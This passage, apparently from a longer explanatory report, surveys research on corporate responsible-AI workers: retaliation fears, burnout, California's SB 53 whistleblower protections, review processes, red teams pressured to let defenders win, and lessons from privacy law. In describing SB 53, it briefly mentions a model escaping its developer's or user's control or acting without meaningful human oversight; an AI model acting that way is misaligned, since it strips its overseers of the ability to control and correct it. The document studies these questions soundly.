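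Interviewees often cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose 2020 departure from Google was widely reported, as evidence of what could happen. Ali and colleagues warn that exhaustion or retaliation could drive such workers out altogether. Companies would then lose some of the people most likely to notice when a product fails users like them.

All of this is evidence of perceived risk. Ali and colleagues did not measure how often companies dismiss ethics workers or refuse to promote them, and they did not compare ethics workers with other employees. Also, 25 interviews cannot show how much more danger one group faces than another. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* reports that some interviewees left their organizations between late 2019 and October 2020, but it gives no reasons, and some employees in any job would have left in that time. The fear still matters, because someone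 who expects to be punished for raising a concern may keep quiet even if the company would not punish them.

### Burnout and moral fatigue

A few people interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* described stress from their work, and the interviewers noticed some people's voices change when asked about ethical tensions or accountability. Burnout also appears in at least six of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Responsible AI teams were often badly short of staff, so people took on tasks well beyond their formal roles. Companies had few design, policy and user-facing positions for this work, and these were often insecure. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report some improvement as companies created dedicated roles, but practitioners still saw far more people assigned to building AI than to responsible AI work.

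Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), based on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with AI practitioners in North America, describes "ethical fatigue", the strain of defending fairness in a workplace that rewards other things. An AI architect said, "You care about ethics, but it always takes a back seat to delivery." Another participant said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to represent inclusive views in otherwise homogeneous teams.

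This supports what Ali and colleagues heard, but adds only a little evidence. Malone-Gawu set out to study bias in AI, and fatigue emerged as a supplementary theme that the interviews did not measure. The dissertation usually reports nine participants, but its table lists ten and it gives eleven at one point. Six of the ten in the table were founders or consultants, whose problems may differ from those of an employee who has to persuade a product manager.

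### What whistleblower law covers

Ali and colleagues recommended stronger whistleblower protections for ethics workers. Participants in the workshop for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also thought employees would need such protections to speak candidly at company meetings.

Two cases at OpenAI show what employees may have at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee,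 which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a federal law, see her firing as part of a pattern, but the public facts don't establish why she lost her job.

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which gives whistleblower protections to some employees of companies developing the most powerful AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it added to an older state law that protects employees in every industry who report illegal conduct. How well the two laws protect an ethics worker depends heavily on the concern the worker reports.

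| Concern | Protection for an employee in California |
|---|---|
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon. | SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, if the danger meets its definition of a catastrophic risk. |
| A large developer published a misleading statement about its safety framework. | Any employee of the developer may report it, because SB 53 makes such statements illegal. |
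| A company's model breaks a law against discrimination. | The older law protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe this. |
| A model works less well for one group but breaks no law. | Neither law protects the employee. |

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Neither bias nor danger to children qualifies on its own. The ethics worker with the speech-recognition feature would be protected only if she had reason to think its errors were illegal.

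It is also unclear who may report a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but says courts may have to decide. Contractors generally have no protection under either law, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

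According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee need only show that a report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

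These rights applied at very few companies at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two developers that met the law's threshold for computing power, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI clearly had enough revenue to count as large. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial amount for a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Employees can also sue for damages and a court order, which is a more serious deterrent.

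## What formal roles and review processes change

Many of the practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* did their own jobs, often did the ethics work on top, and then had to redesign the company's procedures and persuade colleagues to follow them. They wanted the company to take over the redesigning and persuading. Formalization is meant to do this by turning ethics work that depends on individuals into defined roles, required reviews and standard tools.

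### Four questions for a company

The researchers sorted practitioners' accounts into prevalent practices, emerging practices that fewer practitioners had seen, and hopes for an ideal future. They then organized the accounts around four questions they think every company has to answer.

| Question | Prevalent practice | Emerging practice | Hoped-for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | The company reacts to bad press or pressure from regulators. | The company looks for problems and deals with them before a launch. | Company-wide procedures help staff anticipate risks. |
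| How do we measure success? | Managers argue from poorly informed ideas about how much performance ethics will cost. | The company adopts metrics and procedures for evaluating responsible AI projects. | Success includes a product's effect on society, backed by data. |
| Which internal structures do we rely on? | Nobody is accountable, and unclear roles mean that work gets missed. | Staff add support for the work to existing structures. | Responsible AI is part of every process that product teams follow. |
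| How do we resolve tensions? | Incentives for individuals and teams conflict with the company's stated mission. | Rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with the tensions they find. | Leaders turn the mission into goals for each team and employee. |

Some companies already had internal review boards, ways to escalate problems to management, and procedures for holding teams to their promises. When interviewers asked about an ideal future, most practitioners imagined a required review before releasing any new feature. One suggested a new operations role to monitor systems after launch. Another wondered whether the company should work at all with customers who refused to assess the systems they bought.

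Most rows of the table describe progress from left to right, but the last describes a change that the researchers warn leads a company away from the goal. Some companies had moved ethical disagreements out of personal relationships and into official processes, but kept the old incentives. Research and product teams then struggled to justify work that would not improve the usual metrics.

In the speech-recognition example, the company could require a fairness review for every feature and still judge the product manager by the launch date. The ethics worker would no longer have to persuade anyone to let her join the project, but the manager would still lose as much by acting on her findings. The company would also have a completed review to show anyone who complained.

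The researchers found that the other emerging practices helped, mostly by freeing up time people had spent on internal campaigning. They based this on practitioners' accounts and did not check whether any products had changed.

### The power to stop a system

After the interviews, the researchers held a workshop at a machine-learning conference. They described an imaginary company that followed the prevalent practices and asked groups of four to six people how to improve it. Several groups said that before anyone tries to make a system fair, someone should ask whether the company ought to build it, and that work has to stop if the answer is no. They proposed veto power at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees, investors and board members, and said nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop.

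A veto would give ethics workers the authority they most often lack, but the groups that proposed it did not explain who would settle disagreements. If every employee's veto were final, one person could halt a product for a poor reason. For individual employees, the groups had in mind whistleblower protections, which make it safer to object but do not stop a launch.

The groups also recommended coordinating pressure from inside and outside the company, since employees have better information and outsiders have less to fear from speaking up. They wanted better communication among employees, leaders and users, such as through regular town halls. They advised companies to plan these changes together, because each depends on the others.

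These were untested proposals from a self-selected group of people interested in responsible AI, and the researchers offered them as a starting point for experiments. Several years later, Deng and colleagues found that algorithm review boards, the closest match to the committees workshop participants imagined, were still rare and often lacked clear authority.

### Establishing a practice and changing a product

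Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people who lived in the United States and worked at eight technology companies. Some of these companies had the kind of release procedures that practitioners had hoped for a few years earlier. The researchers asked separately how ethics workers establish a practice and whether the practice then changes a product. Earlier research on privacy had shown that a company can establish a practice without changing its products.

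Practices usually started small. An ethics team would build a fairness metric for one product, try it out, and then turn it into a tool for other teams. Some teams added their metrics to the company's A/B testing system, so engineers saw a change's effects on fairness and on the business side by side. Required reviews also took time to establish. One interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part while a review was still optional.

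At the companies with the most developed procedures, a product had to pass several checkpoints, and named individuals had to approve each stage. Product teams documented risks and test results, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics workers could ask for essential changes before a release and schedule fixes that would take longer for later releases. Few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had a comparable process.

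These procedures gave ethics workers more influence but seldom the final decision. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures recalled being told, for a major launch, that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team kept the feature as it was because it hoped to sell it. The product team did accept more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

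Ethics workers had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts a product team's work, but fixing it can delay a launch or remove something customers want. Under time pressure, companies often chose quick fixes. One introduced a list of blocked terms just before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other company systems.

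The applied scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should have the final say, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

Many interviewees admitted that they could not see how product teams reached their decisions, which limited what they could tell the researchers about their own influence. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that if a company's testing system includes a bias metric, its ethics team can count how often an update fails the test and the company approves it anyway. This would measure decoupling directly, but the researchers do not report that any company has done it.

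### Why the result is "minimum viable ethics"

Ahlawat and colleagues use the term "minimum viable ethics" for ethics work that goes only as far as a company's existing priorities allow. They adapted it from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Their interviewees could often get a product changed by presenting a problem as a legal risk or a defect. The interviewees also had unusual power during a crisis, such as a public scandal, and sometimes used it to start projects that continued afterward.

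Legal arguments worked best. One interviewee said a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Arguments about quality worked for problems such as a chatbot making things up, because customers dislike them. Some interviewees used these arguments tactically, as Kate did, but others sincerely believed that ethics meant making a product that works equally well for everyone.

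Other concerns fared badly. A manager who worked mainly on fairness said that when a problem carries no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer at a social-media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a share of the platform's total to affect its main goals.

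Attention to users' experience can lead a company toward the wrong decision. Executives at one platform wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to make the platform more entertaining. Ethics workers had to argue that some of this content was valuable to society.

Meeting only the legal minimum can still be worthwhile, because civil rights law covers some serious harms. Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in ad delivery.

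### Specialized roles and routine testing

Deng and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, covers research up to August 2025. In the early studies it covers, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and others had done so only after an informal chat with colleagues. From 2023, researchers increasingly met engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with official roles in responsible AI. More teams had established procedures for testing fairness and explaining a model's decisions, and some checked for bias while still deciding what problem the model should solve.

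The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Most of it comes from interviews, and the early and late studies mostly involved different people at different companies, which may explain part of the apparent change. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but this change in attitudes may not have affected products. The reviewers also have a stake in the field, since all nine had published studies that qualified for the review and five worked at Microsoft.

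Deng and colleagues do not describe the new roles as a solution. Even managers in responsible AI often spent their hiring budgets on product development, and leaders pushed back when ethics work cost money or delayed a launch. They recommend that companies make someone explicitly responsible for results, give that person staff and the authority to make decisions, and build ethics checks into existing launch approvals. It is unclear how a startup could afford this.

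### Developers who saw no ethical problem

A company can also provide staff and tools and get very little response. At the organization studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, the governance team wrote templates, trained and coached data scientists, and followed their progress. In 2023, the researchers found that one data scientist had skipped the fairness section of a design template and completed only the part on data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another team filled in its templates after the fact to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

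The researchers suspect that news coverage had led developers to think of AI ethics as a matter of race and gender. Developers whose projects involved neither could then overlook risks to privacy or safety. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. A mandate would get her to complete them, but completing them can mean little, as with the team that filled them in afterwards.

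To try to change developers' minds, the researchers built an AI system that writes stories about unexpected harms a practitioner's own product could cause. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to an office's accessible elevator because few people use it, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more generic ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

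The effect is large, and experiments are rare in this field, but this one measured only what people noticed during a study session. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting change in attitude could take years to observe. A developer who notices more harms may also still have no time to fix them.

### Red teams under pressure to lose

Red teams exist to find problems, so their members don't need to be persuaded that problems exist. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or were closely involved in it, including several university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. Serious problems found that late required expensive changes.

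On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win. In a test of weather-forecasting software, the red team broke into the system and paused its sensors. Leaders ordered the attacks to stop, even though the defenders could not fix the flaw. Red teams also tended to be small and junior. One had six junior members facing 17 senior engineers, and another consisted of four part-time interns.

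Official rules did not necessarily make testing more thorough. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the system to produce them. This method could miss any harm that did not involve a listed term. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in the industry, which was enough to avoid attention from regulators.

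Some of this may be specific to China, where the rules for generative AI differ from those in the United States. But American ethics workers also described joining projects late and lacking the authority to require fixes. A dedicated testing team does not seem to solve either problem.

### What privacy law suggests about regulation

The ethics workers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed hoped that regulation and industry standards would support the concerns their companies neglected. They had reason to hope so, since privacy and civil rights laws had already led some companies to create well-funded teams. Deng and colleagues found that even the prospect of regulation can prompt companies to write policies and hire staff.

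Some interviewees had also seen compliance crowd out other work. One had worked on transparency and on explaining models' decisions until the team's focus shifted to compliance. This person said the team was now doing the right thing for the company "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

Privacy professionals went through a similar change earlier, and scholars disagree about how it turned out. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* summarizes a 2015 book by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that ambiguity about privacy could be useful. Without a complete list of requirements, companies relied on the judgment of their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and power. Bamberger and Mulligan thought this encouraged companies to go beyond compliance.

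The legal scholar Ari Waldman, whose work Ahlawat and colleagues discuss, reached a much bleaker conclusion. Vague law lets a company's lawyers and compliance staff, who have an employer to protect, decide what the law means. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" but says little about what those are. A company can choose a convenient interpretation and set up matching policies and reviews. Judges may at first only mention these procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether the company complied, and eventually accept them as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had described the same process in employment discrimination law. Scholars call it legal endogeneity, because the organizations the law is supposed to regulate end up determining what it means.

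The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. As these papers present them, Bamberger and Mulligan were mainly interested in the power of privacy professionals, and Waldman in whether users got more privacy. A chief privacy officer can have a large budget and the board's attention at a company that collects as much data as ever. Waldman's warning is probably more relevant to ethics workers, who already have a good deal of freedom to define their work but little power over products.

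Ahlawat and colleagues therefore want legislators to set specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, especially in sensitive areas, with real penalties for breaking them. They also want independent auditors and researchers to have access to high-risk systems. But a team may stop work as soon as it reaches the required number, as in the speech-recognition example, and fixed requirements can go out of date as models change.

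Deng and colleagues favor rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Under such a rule, the company could still launch the speech-recognition feature with its nine-point gap, but it would have to put its reasons in writing. If a journalist later reported the gap, the ethics worker could point to a record showing that she had asked for another month.
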